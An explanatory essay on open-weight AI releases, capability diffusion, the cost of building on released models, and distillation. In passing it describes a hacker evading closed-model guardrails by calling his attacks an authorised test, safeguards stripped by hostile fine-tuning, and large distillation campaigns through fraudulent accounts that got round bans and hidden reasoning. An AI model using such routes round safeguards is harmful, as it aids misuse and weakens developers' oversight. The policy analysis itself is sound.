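# Whether open releases of AI models make the spread of AI capabilities inevitable

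## The futility argument and how it could make itself true

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of numbers called parameters or weights, which are set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer's app or programming interface.

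Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes access as a spectrum that runs from systems a company keeps for internal use, through hosted services, to releases of weights, training data and code together. The sharpest change comes when the weights become public. A developer that has kept the weights private can update safety filters, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or shut the model down. Once they are public, the developer can't recall or control the copies, and anyone who has one can retrain it, remove the safeguards or pass it on. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of practice in the main jurisdictions, developers and governments share no standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly. The decision therefore falls largely to each developer, whose beliefs about what other developers will do can influence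 it.

Developers first train a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. This is the largest stage of training. They then make the model useful through post-training, which is usually cheaper. One form of post-training is fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. Improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international expert review. Someone who downloads a base model can skip the most expensive stage and start with post-training.

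Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to other developers and the public. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* lists open publication, replication, theft and leaks among its routes. The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached at a given date. The models at the frontier are usually closed, and much of the dispute about openness concerns how soon everyone else reaches capabilities that were once at the frontier.

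### The case that withholding is futile

A common argument for publishing weights, or at least for not worrying much about who publishes them, is that holding a model back achieves little because others will soon release its equivalent. It has four premises:

1. Other developers will soon be able to build a model with the same capability.
2. At least one of them will publish the weights.
3. Once anyone can download such a model, people who mean harm can use it, whatever the first developer did.
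4. The short delay that withholding buys is worth less than what withholding costs.

Therefore a developer that withholds its model achieves little of value.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026) makes most of this case for cybersecurity. Mythos is a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first offered to only a few organisations, because of its skill at finding software flaws. Uren was writing in June, just after the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Independent evaluators had found that Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks with closed models released only six weeks to two months before it, though it was weaker at discovering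 and exploiting vulnerabilities. Uren also describes a not very skilled hacker who used two closed models to break into at least 14 companies, and who could by June have done the same with an open-weight model on his own machine. Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk and put their effort into securing computer systems.

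Part of this evidence has little to do with open weights. The hacker used closed models with safeguards and described the work as an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, one model flagged a single violation and the other flagged nine. This is a good reason to distrust guardrails, but it does not make it more likely that somebody will publish the next Mythos. Uren's conclusion is also advice to governments about where to focus their efforts. A developer could accept all of it and still keep its weights private, since securing the world's software takes time and a delay would help.

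The R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, a commentary from an American think tank, argues more bluntly that a company can restrict a model but not the capability. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, reached comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models in parallel. Finding flaws is easier in programs where someone has just announced them, so the comparison may overstate the older models' ability. Both firms used models that other developers had already published, so if the episode shows that restricting Mythos was futile, those earlier releases are part of the reason.

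Something similar is true of a milder version of the argument, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. That essay puts the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most, and concludes that building resilience should come first. It attributes the short gap to open-weight models and to the access that frontier companies themselves sell. Two years earlier, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had argued that controlling diffusion becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It called for adaptation alongside control, whereas Uren would largely replace control with adaptation.

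Someone can think open models are inevitable and still reject the futility argument. Stephen Casper, who works on AI safeguards at MIT, gave a talk in late 2025 called *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, whose full title ends "Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable". The word "inevitable" appears only in the title, and the talk is mostly about improving safeguards. Safeguards that developers add in post-training fail after a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at best. Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data did about ten times better than earlier post-training methods. Casper infers that if powerful open models are coming anyway, developers should do more before they release one. Developers could agree entirely about the forecast and still draw either Uren's conclusion or Casper's.

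### Predictions that come true because people believe them

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948) describes an imaginary bank that is solvent in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and enough depositors believe it to form long lines at the counters. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the withdrawals make the bank fail. Afterwards, the people who spread the rumour can cite the failure as proof that they were right from the start.

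A self-fulfilling prediction, in this sense, comes true only because people believe it and act on it. Another of Merton's examples is a war that two countries think inevitable. Each arms against the other, which helps to bring the war about. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022) describes a version of the bank run that fits AI developers better, in which the rumour is that other depositors are about to withdraw more than the bank can pay. Depositors who believe this have good reason to withdraw their money even from a sound bank, much as a developer may see no point in holding back a model once it expects its rivals to publish theirs.

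Some predictions come true or fail regardless of whether people believe them. Merton points out that forecasts of the return of Halley's comet do not change its orbit. The futility argument would be a prediction of this kind if cheaper computing and independent discovery were going to put each capability within everyone's reach on about the same date, whatever developers believed. Merton also mentions the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that fails because it changes how people behave. A forecast that anyone will soon be able to download a dangerous model could defeat itself by alarming governments into making testing compulsory, or by persuading developers to hold back together.

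A self-fulfilling prediction and one that was true all along look the same, because both come true. Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, distinguishes them by asking whether the outcome would change if the belief changed and everything else stayed the same. For AI, the test is whether developers would publish less, or later, if they thought that equivalent models were years away. If the belief only helps justify a decision that a developer has made for other reasons, such as winning customers, the prediction is not self-fulfilling. Merton required the belief to be false at first. Biggs drops this requirement because often nobody can say what was true beforehand, and requires instead that a different belief would have created a different reality. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake their own effect for an independent fact. This condition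 fits bank customers better than AI developers, who may know that their release contributes to the next one and publish anyway.

Self-fulfilling panic caused some American bank failures, but most had other causes, which is a reason not to assume self-fulfilment everywhere. Merton reports that bank suspensions averaged 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929 and 28 a year once the government had insured deposits and passed other banking laws, which seems to suggest that removing the reason to panic also removes the panic. In the historical studies that Biggs reviews, however, the banks that failed in the 1930s had differed from the survivors beforehand, and there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Where individual states insured deposits in the 1920s, the insurance roughly halved the suspensions that regulators blamed on runs, but those were a small share of all suspensions.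 Likewise, the belief that AI capabilities will inevitably spread could contribute to their spread while other causes account for most of it.

### Being able to build a model and being able to download one

People who make the futility argument often conflate the premise that others will be able to build an equivalent model with the premise that one of them will publish it. The first concerns the replication lag, which is the time until a second developer can build a model with a given capability. The second concerns the availability lag, which is the time until anyone can download a model with that capability.

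Suppose a company reaches some capability in January. A rival reaches it in June, two more follow by the autumn, and all four keep their weights private. A fifth company then publishes an equivalent model the following March. The replication lag is five months and the availability lag is fourteen. If the fifth company had also kept its weights private, the replication lag would still be five months, but the availability lag would continue until a developer published its weights or they were leaked or stolen. Until then, rivals would have a capability that the public did not. If the first company had published its weights in January, the availability lag would have been zero, because the public could have used the model without anyone replicating it.

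Whether withholding fails depends on whom one is worried about, so evidence that rivals catch up quickly does not show that it fails. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to an authoritarian state's army and security services. That danger depends on the replication lag and hardly at all on who publishes weights. The danger from a criminal group that could never train a frontier model depends almost entirely on the availability lag. Commey (2026) makes the general point in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding delays only the actors that lack another route to a comparable capability. Those routes include independent development, theft, access through intermediaries, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A well-funded attacker may have several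 of these routes while the people defending a small organisation may have none, in which case withholding can delay the defenders longer than the attacker.

Being able to download a model also doesn't mean being able to use it. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, published the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 in July 2026, eleven days after opening hosted access to it. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run such models, so as Commey notes, most people who can download K3 are far from being able to run it. In practice, the release ended the availability lag only for those with enough hardware.

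In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner argues for making the most of adaptation buffers. In an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, she explains that a buffer is the time between the first demonstration of a capability and wide access to it, which society can use to build resilience. This is close to the availability lag. Toner rejects nonproliferation as a strategy, but a buffer is useful only if it has some length, so what shortens it matters even on her view.

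### The loop

The R Street and Knight examples already hint at how the futility argument might help to make itself true. Spelled out, the loop has four links:

1. An open release lowers the cost, for other developers, of building a capable model.
2. More developers catch up sooner, and the lags shorten.
3. With capable models already public, the next release looks less risky, and restraint (a developer's decision to withhold, delay or limit access to its weights) looks less useful.
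4. More developers publish their weights, and each release lowers costs again.

An open release can shorten other developers' lag for engineering and financial reasons. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through problems step by step, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, together with six smaller models it had made by distillation. Commey thinks this made an adequate substitute easier for several kinds of actor to get, and shortened any advantage an American company could have gained by being the only one to withhold its models. This is an interpretation of one case, and Commey does not estimate the size of the effect. The effect would be small if other developers had been about to reach the same capabilities anyway, or if a shortage of chips held them back more than a shortage of good models to start from.

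Whether shorter lags lead to more releases depends on people's judgement. Developers often assess a release by its marginal risk, the risk that a model adds compared with a stated baseline. When the baseline is the best model already available, each release raises it for the next one. Keeping the baseline fixed, for example at the world before modern AI, would break this loop. Developers may also publish for reasons unrelated to risk. Zhang notes that competitive and geopolitical pressures already discourage restraint by any single developer, and those pressures would remain even if everyone stopped believing that restraint is futile.

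The loop could operate even if all the beliefs involved were accurate. A developer that publishes its model because equivalent models are already public is responding to a fact that earlier releases created, which is ordinary feedback. Merton's concept applies more strictly when a developer publishes because it expects others to do so soon, and the others would have done so later, or never, without that release. The effect can also be partial. If belief in futility cut an availability lag from two years to six months, the capability would have spread in either case, but the premise that the delay is too short to matter would be true mostly because people had believed it.

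In *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI*, an investor's newsletter, Kevin Gee (2026) calls open AI "overdetermined" and expects it to spread whatever the closed companies do, in part because chipmakers and other firms earn more when models are cheap and will pay to have open ones built. But Gee also says that one strength of open development is that each laboratory can build immediately on what the others have published. The spread of open models may therefore depend a great deal on previous open releases, even if it does not depend on the closed companies.

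The loop is a causal claim, and people who welcome diffusion can accept it as readily as people who fear it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose backers include Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, praises open weights because startups and universities can build on advanced models without training one from scratch, which is the loop's first link described as a benefit. The letter also says that a strong AI ecosystem "is not a foregone conclusion" and asks policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. That request would have little point if such models will spread at the same pace whatever anyone decides. Amodei agrees with much of the letter and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He mainly disagrees with it about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and the loop could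 be real whichever side is right.

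## How released weights lower the cost of the next model

The first link in the loop depends on the work a developer avoids by downloading a base model and going straight to post-training. Otherwise, the developer would have to collect trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), design a model, and train it for weeks on thousands of specialised chips, with some risk that the run fails.

How much this saves depends on how the total cost is split between the two stages. The saving was very large for one well-documented model from early 2025 and looks much smaller for some 2026 products.

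### What V3 and R1 cost

DeepSeek published the weights of V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024. A month later it published R1, a reasoning model it made by adding post-training to V3's base model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) calculate each model's costs by counting hours of work on the H800, an Nvidia chip, and assuming a rent of $2 per hour for each chip.

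| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: training the base model | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extending it to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training R1-Zero, a first version | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training the final model | 41,000 | $82,000 |

A developer who downloads the base model avoids the costs in the first two rows, about $5.57 million, and pays only for the three R1 rows, which total $294,000. Paying for both would cost about $5.86 million, so the download saves 95% of the total.

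The last 5% improved the model a great deal. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it examples to copy. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and DeepSeek used simple rules to check whether each final result was right. Training then made the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the average of the 16. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

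These totals cover only the final, successful training runs. The V3 total excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and its trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The R1 total excludes trials on a smaller model of 30 billion parameters, for which DeepSeek gives no cost. Both totals are chip hours multiplied by two dollars, so neither includes salaries or the purchase of data. An outsider who downloads V3 does not have to repeat the research behind it but does have to do post-training research, so the true saving could be larger or smaller than 95%. The V3 figure is plausible for what it covers. Using general formulas that relate a model's size and training data to the computing it needs, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

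In December 2024, developers outside DeepSeek could start from the V3 weights, but they could not have counted on making R1 for $294,000. DeepSeek did not explain its method until it published the R1 paper the following month.

### When post-training is the larger bill

Governments that want a model in their own languages face the same choice between building and adapting. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the training effort for two models with 70 billion parameters each. Apertus was trained from scratch, which took about 6 million chip hours. The developers of SEA-LION adapted Llama, Meta's open-weight model, to Southeast Asian languages in about 76,000 chip hours. The two projects had different aims and used somewhat different chips, so the ratio of nearly eighty to one is only a rough guide to how much computing adaptation saves.

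Adaptation is not always so cheap. The same comparison puts the cost of reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, at $530,000. That figure excludes an earlier stage in which the developer continued the base training on another 7.5 trillion tokens, about half as many as DeepSeek used for all of V3. The cost of reinforcement learning alone can therefore be much lower than the full cost of adapting a model.

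A company that starts from released weights can still do most of the computing behind its model itself. Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. After users noticed references to Kimi in it, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base. Composer 2.5 followed in May, built from the same Kimi checkpoint. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports a chart in which Cursor attributes 85% of the computing to its own training and 15% to Moonshot's.

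If Cursor had trained the base model itself, its computing bill would have been about a third larger for Composer 2 and less than a fifth larger for Composer 2.5. For R1, training the base would have multiplied the bill by twenty. If improvements keep coming mainly from post-training, and developers keep spending more on it, a free base will save them a smaller and smaller share of the total cost.

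However, I think a base is worth more than its share of computing suggests. A company that skips the first stage also saves months and avoids the risk of ending up with a poor model. Recode China AI's *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley* points out that mid-sized application startups lack the money and chips to train a base model, and that richer organisations have tried and failed. These startups do have data from their own users, which is useful mainly in post-training, so an open base lets them compete where they are strong.

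Some companies that build on open models may outgrow them. Cursor built a competitive product on an open base, but that base was apparently not enough for what it wanted to build next. Alongside Composer 2.5, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computing in total.

### New abilities from an old base

A model's abilities at release are a poor guide to what its base model can eventually do. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2. Z.ai states on the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, that the two share a base model and that all of the gains came from post-training.

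GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, up from its predecessor's 77.2%. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), this benchmark tests whether a model can write an input that triggers a known bug in a real program, which is easier than discovering a new one. The gains were larger in exploitation, which means turning a bug into a working attack. On ExploitBench, which covers bugs in the JavaScript engine V8, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks within two hours, while its predecessor solved 29.

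According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai did this mostly by applying the GLM-5.2 recipe to a larger and more varied set of environments. These are simulated workspaces where a model attempts tasks and earns rewards. Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could write, so it had AI agents build them. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and then scored the attempts. Z.ai wanted to improve the model's ability to find security flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them improved well beyond what Z.ai had intended.

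So a base that was already public in June could be trained into a much more capable model by August. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing, but anyone could already download GLM-5.2 and try to train the same skills into it. It is unclear whether outsiders could have succeeded, because Z.ai had its own recipe, its own environments and the people who had made the previous version. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in February that the open ecosystem generally lacks frontier-quality post-training recipes, especially for specialised tasks (Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*). GLM-5.3 is therefore good evidence of how much one base could be improved, but weak evidence about who could make those improvements.

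For outsiders, a better example is the experiment in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI had recently introduced o1, a closed model that reasons at length before it answers, but had not published the method. The researchers, most of them at universities, wanted the simplest way to get similar behaviour. They collected about 59,000 questions, had a Google model write out its reasoning for each, and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted. They used these to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba had published in September 2024. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip hours.

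The model solved 8 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME before the training and 15 afterwards. The score rose to 17 when the software sometimes kept the model from ending its reasoning and added the word "Wait", which often led it to find a mistake. That put it ahead of o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's o1, on this test, though well behind the full o1. Asking the original model each question 64 times and taking the most common answer did not match the trained model's score, so the improvement did not come only from using more computing on each question.

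A thousand examples seem far too few to teach a model much mathematics, so *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was latent in the pretrained weights and the examples brought it out. Training on all 59,000 questions added little, which fits this reading. But DeepSeek fine-tuned a closely related Qwen model of the same size on 800,000 examples and reached 72.6% on the AIME, compared with 56.7% for s1. A model's abilities therefore seem to depend partly on how much post-training it receives.

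The s1 experiment shows that the availability lag can end when somebody publishes a new method, and not only when somebody publishes a sufficiently capable model, as people usually assume. The weights s1 used had been public for months before its method appeared. A developer who tests a model before publishing it can measure only what the methods available at the time bring out, and cannot withdraw the weights when a better method appears. Later methods also make it harder to say which release was responsible for the spread of a capability. Qwen2.5 was not much of a reasoning model when Alibaba released it, but a cheap reasoning model would have been harder to make without it.

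### What developers reuse besides weights

Developers also copy each other's designs. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an earlier model in Z.ai's series, describes how the company adopted DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. The sparse version relates each token to only a selection of earlier ones, which cut Z.ai's training and running costs. noze notes that GLM-5.2 adds a mechanism that reuses the same selection across several layers, cutting the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 on very long texts. Developers of later models can build on both methods.

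Many Chinese laboratories at first built on Meta's Llama and its architecture, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute. Lambert observes that Chinese laboratories still build on their peers' innovations and deliberately share ideas, and suggests that this helps them settle on new standards faster. A popular open model also becomes the standard one that researchers use for experiments. That model used to be Llama and is now Alibaba's Qwen. A researcher who finds an improvement has therefore probably shown that it works on a Qwen model, and others can use it there immediately.

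Developers who build on released weights can also use software that others have made for training and running the models. Cursor, for example, did not have to set up Kimi K2.5 by itself. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot explains that Cursor used the model through Fireworks, a company that hosts open models and lets customers apply reinforcement learning to them. noze describes a program called colibri that runs GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, on about 25 gigabytes of memory by loading parts of the model from disk as needed. It is slow, but it lets people who cannot afford the normal hardware use the model. Fireworks and colibri's developers have a reason to do this work only because the weights are public.

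Designs and recipes can spread through a paper alone, without released weights. Z.ai needed DeepSeek's description of sparse attention but did not strictly need its weights. Other developers could therefore still use a company's methods if it published them but kept its weights private. If it released the weights without explaining its methods, others would still avoid the cost of base training.

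Licences could in principle limit reuse. DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 have a licence that permits almost any use, but Moonshot requires a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to Kimi K3. Lambert (2026) says in the lecture *Open Language Models* that courts have not tested many of these conditions. Developers often ignore them on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared the licences of original and derived models on the site in about 320,000 cases. The licence changed in 15% of them, mostly to a less restrictive one, even where this may have broken the original terms.

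### Whether outsiders can improve on an open model

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that open weights help people build better models. In a footnote to *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Alexander recalls objecting to OpenAI's original plan to be open. Before anyone knew how much computing and training would matter, it seemed that AI would consist of algorithms and that anybody who had them could be a frontier laboratory. Now, Alexander writes, people with an open model "can use it but not improve upon it". If that were right, the loop would fail at its first step, since a release would spread one model without helping anyone make the next.

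Most activity on Hugging Face fits this description fairly well. Laufer and colleagues mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models there, using developers' own labels for what they started from. One tree begins with a language model from IBM's Granite series and contains 146 derivatives. Of the 18 models derived directly from the Granite model, 13 are quantizations, copies that store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Quantization adds no ability. GLM-5.3 looks similar. By early September 2026, soon after the weights came out, its page showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 quantizations, but only three fine-tuned versions.

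*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from the same site. Groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22% of downloads of recent models. A few users of very large models raised the average size of models downloaded in 2025 to about 20 billion parameters, but the median model had only 406 million, far fewer than a frontier model.

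But these counts miss much of the serious work, because they include only what people upload and label. Cursor's models are available through its own software, and a model that a company fine-tunes privately does not appear in a family tree. Tenet, the clearest counterexample to Alexander, is one of these uncounted models. Harvey, an American company that sells AI tools to law firms, made it by post-training Kimi K3 and announced it in August 2026. The work took two months on about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to IT之家's *OpenAI投资的美国AI公司转用中国开源模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is at most about 220,000 chip hours. In Harvey's own tests of long legal tasks, Tenet did better than Kimi K3 and two leading closed models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On one of these benchmarks it completed nearly twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI亲儿子反水，认中国模型做「赛博义父」* (2026).

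Similarly, Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Alexander's claim is therefore false if taken literally, but it is much more plausible as a claim about most users or about general ability. Harvey and Cursor each improved a model in the field where they had unusual data and expertise, which doesn't imply that either could build a better general-purpose model than Moonshot's.

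The loop requires only a few capable developers to improve released models. In the IBM family tree, for example, only two of the 18 direct descendants, both fine-tuned models, had descendants of their own, but the remaining 128 models all came from those two. The number of people who merely run a model is relevant to misuse, but it is a poor guide to how fast the next model will arrive.

A more serious difficulty is that companies often keep their improved models private. Harvey built Tenet as an in-house model, and Cursor sells access to Composer. Moonshot's releases helped both companies catch up in their fields, which shortens the replication lag, but the public cannot download the results. For the loop to continue, someone has to publish what they build on an open base. DeepSeek did this when it released R1 along with six smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. One of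 the six, with 32 billion parameters, came within two percentage points of OpenAI's closed o1 on the AIME. Besides Alibaba's weights, that model required 800,000 training examples, which DeepSeek had prepared with the help of its own larger models.

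## How models learn from other models' outputs

DeepSeek's use of its larger models to teach smaller ones is an example of distillation. Other developers can distil an openly released model as well as build on it directly. But they can also distil a closed model that they reach only through an interface, and those gains don't depend on open releases. How much the loop explains therefore depends partly on how much developers learn from closed models.

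### Matching probabilities and imitating text

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. Researchers call the model that supplies the outputs the teacher, and the model that learns from them the student. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities. Training does this by reducing a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss at each position in a text is:

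*L* = −Σ *p*(*w*) ln *q*(*w*)

Here *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for the word *w*, *q*(*w*) is the student's, and the sum runs over every word in the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

Suppose a text begins "For breakfast she had some", and only three words can follow.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push from matching probabilities | Push from imitating "toast" |
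|---|---|---|---|---|
| toast | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| eggs | 0.39 | 0.30 | +0.09 | −0.30 |
| soap | 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.29 | −0.30 |

The loss is 1.03 and would fall to 0.72 if the student matched the teacher exactly. The last two columns show how strongly training pushes the student's score for each word up or down. This push equals the target probability minus the student's current probability.

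In the other form of distillation, the student trains only on the text the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "toast", the target is 1 for "toast" and 0 for everything else, so training pushes "eggs" down as hard as "soap". The student can still learn that "eggs" is a likely answer, because the teacher will write it in about 39 of every 100 samples. But learning this takes many samples, while the full probabilities would have shown it at once.

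The small probabilities can carry a lot of information. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 146 errors on the test. A larger network made 67. When the small network was also trained to match the larger one's probabilities, its errors fell to 74. In another trial, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, even though it had learned what a 3 looks like only from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for other digits. The researchers made such small probabilities count for more by using a setting called temperature. In the breakfast example, a temperature of 2 would raise the teacher's figure for "soap" from 1% to about 7%.

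Anyone who has a model's weights can run it and see the probability it assigns to each possible next token. Commercial interfaces usually return only text, which rules out distillation from those probabilities, as Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Weights also let a student imitate the teacher's internal layers. Even with open weights, models from different families often divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be compared directly without a mapping between them, as *Thoughts on knowledge distillation* describes.

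The difference between the two forms may be growing more important. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert notes that post-training increasingly relies on on-policy distillation from several teachers, in which the student writes an answer that is graded token by token using the teachers' probabilities. A developer can get those probabilities from its own models or from open ones, but not from an interface that returns only text.

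### What R1's students learned

DeepSeek used only text to train the six Qwen and Llama models, even though it had R1's weights. To build the training set, it had a version of R1 write several answers to each problem, kept the correct ones, and discarded those that mixed languages or were hard to read. To the resulting 600,000 or so examples of reasoning, DeepSeek added about 200,000 on other tasks, such as writing and factual question answering. The full set contained about 4.3 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the text used to train V3. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the six models on it without reinforcement learning.

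It also tried the alternative, giving Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning with no teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two results:

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
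| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation scored higher on every test and needed far less computing. Even the smallest student model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME, three times the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Some of the gap came from DeepSeek's reinforcement learning recipe, which others soon improved. *DAPO* (2025) describes a recipe that reached 50% on the AIME from the same base model in half as many training steps as DeepSeek's. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the DAPO model averaged 93.6%, compared with 91.4% for a model distilled from R1. However, both models scored near the maximum on those tests, and on the AIME the DAPO model still trails DeepSeek's distilled model by more than 20 points.

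Outsiders could use R1 as a teacher too. Within four months of R1's release, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) had collected the model's answers to 920 old AIME problems. It kept the wrong ones, about 15% of the total, and training on this small set still beat direct reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that an open release can save others a lot of post-training work. It is weaker evidence that a release helps others advance the frontier, since a student that imitates R1 mostly learns what R1 can already do. DeepSeek concluded that going further may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

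### Permission to learn from a model

Models trained on R1's outputs needed only its text, so the main advantage of using an open model for this may be legal and practical. R1's MIT licence permits almost any use, whereas the American companies that sell access to closed models forbid customers from using the outputs to build competitors. Lambert recalls that academics and small open developers in the United States worried a lot about these terms in 2022 and 2023, then worried less because no company had enforced them against a smaller developer.

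A large developer can't count on that tolerance. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American company that trained the base of its model Inkling independently but started the fine-tuning with text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Using GPT or Claude in the same way would have broken their terms. Microsoft and the other backers of the July 2026 letter defend distillation as a normal technique but accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern.

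Closed developers can also hide a model's reasoning, which is much better training material than the answer alone. The s1 paper got its 1,000 examples from a Google model whose reasoning was visible. Google later hid the reasoning in its Gemini models, and Lambert thinks it probably did so because it feared distillation. A developer that publishes weights can't do this, because anyone who runs the model can see everything it writes.

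### Distillation from closed models

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Most of the requests concerned coding, software tool use, and agentic reasoning, in which a model plans and carries out a task over many steps.

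According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which gets around the fact that Claude's real reasoning is hidden. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, to use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude while MiniMax was still training its model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

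Other American companies made similar complaints that month. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. In April, a White House memo accused mostly China-based actors of running "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, between late April and early June, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think tank report that collects these figures, notes that nobody outside Anthropic has verified them.

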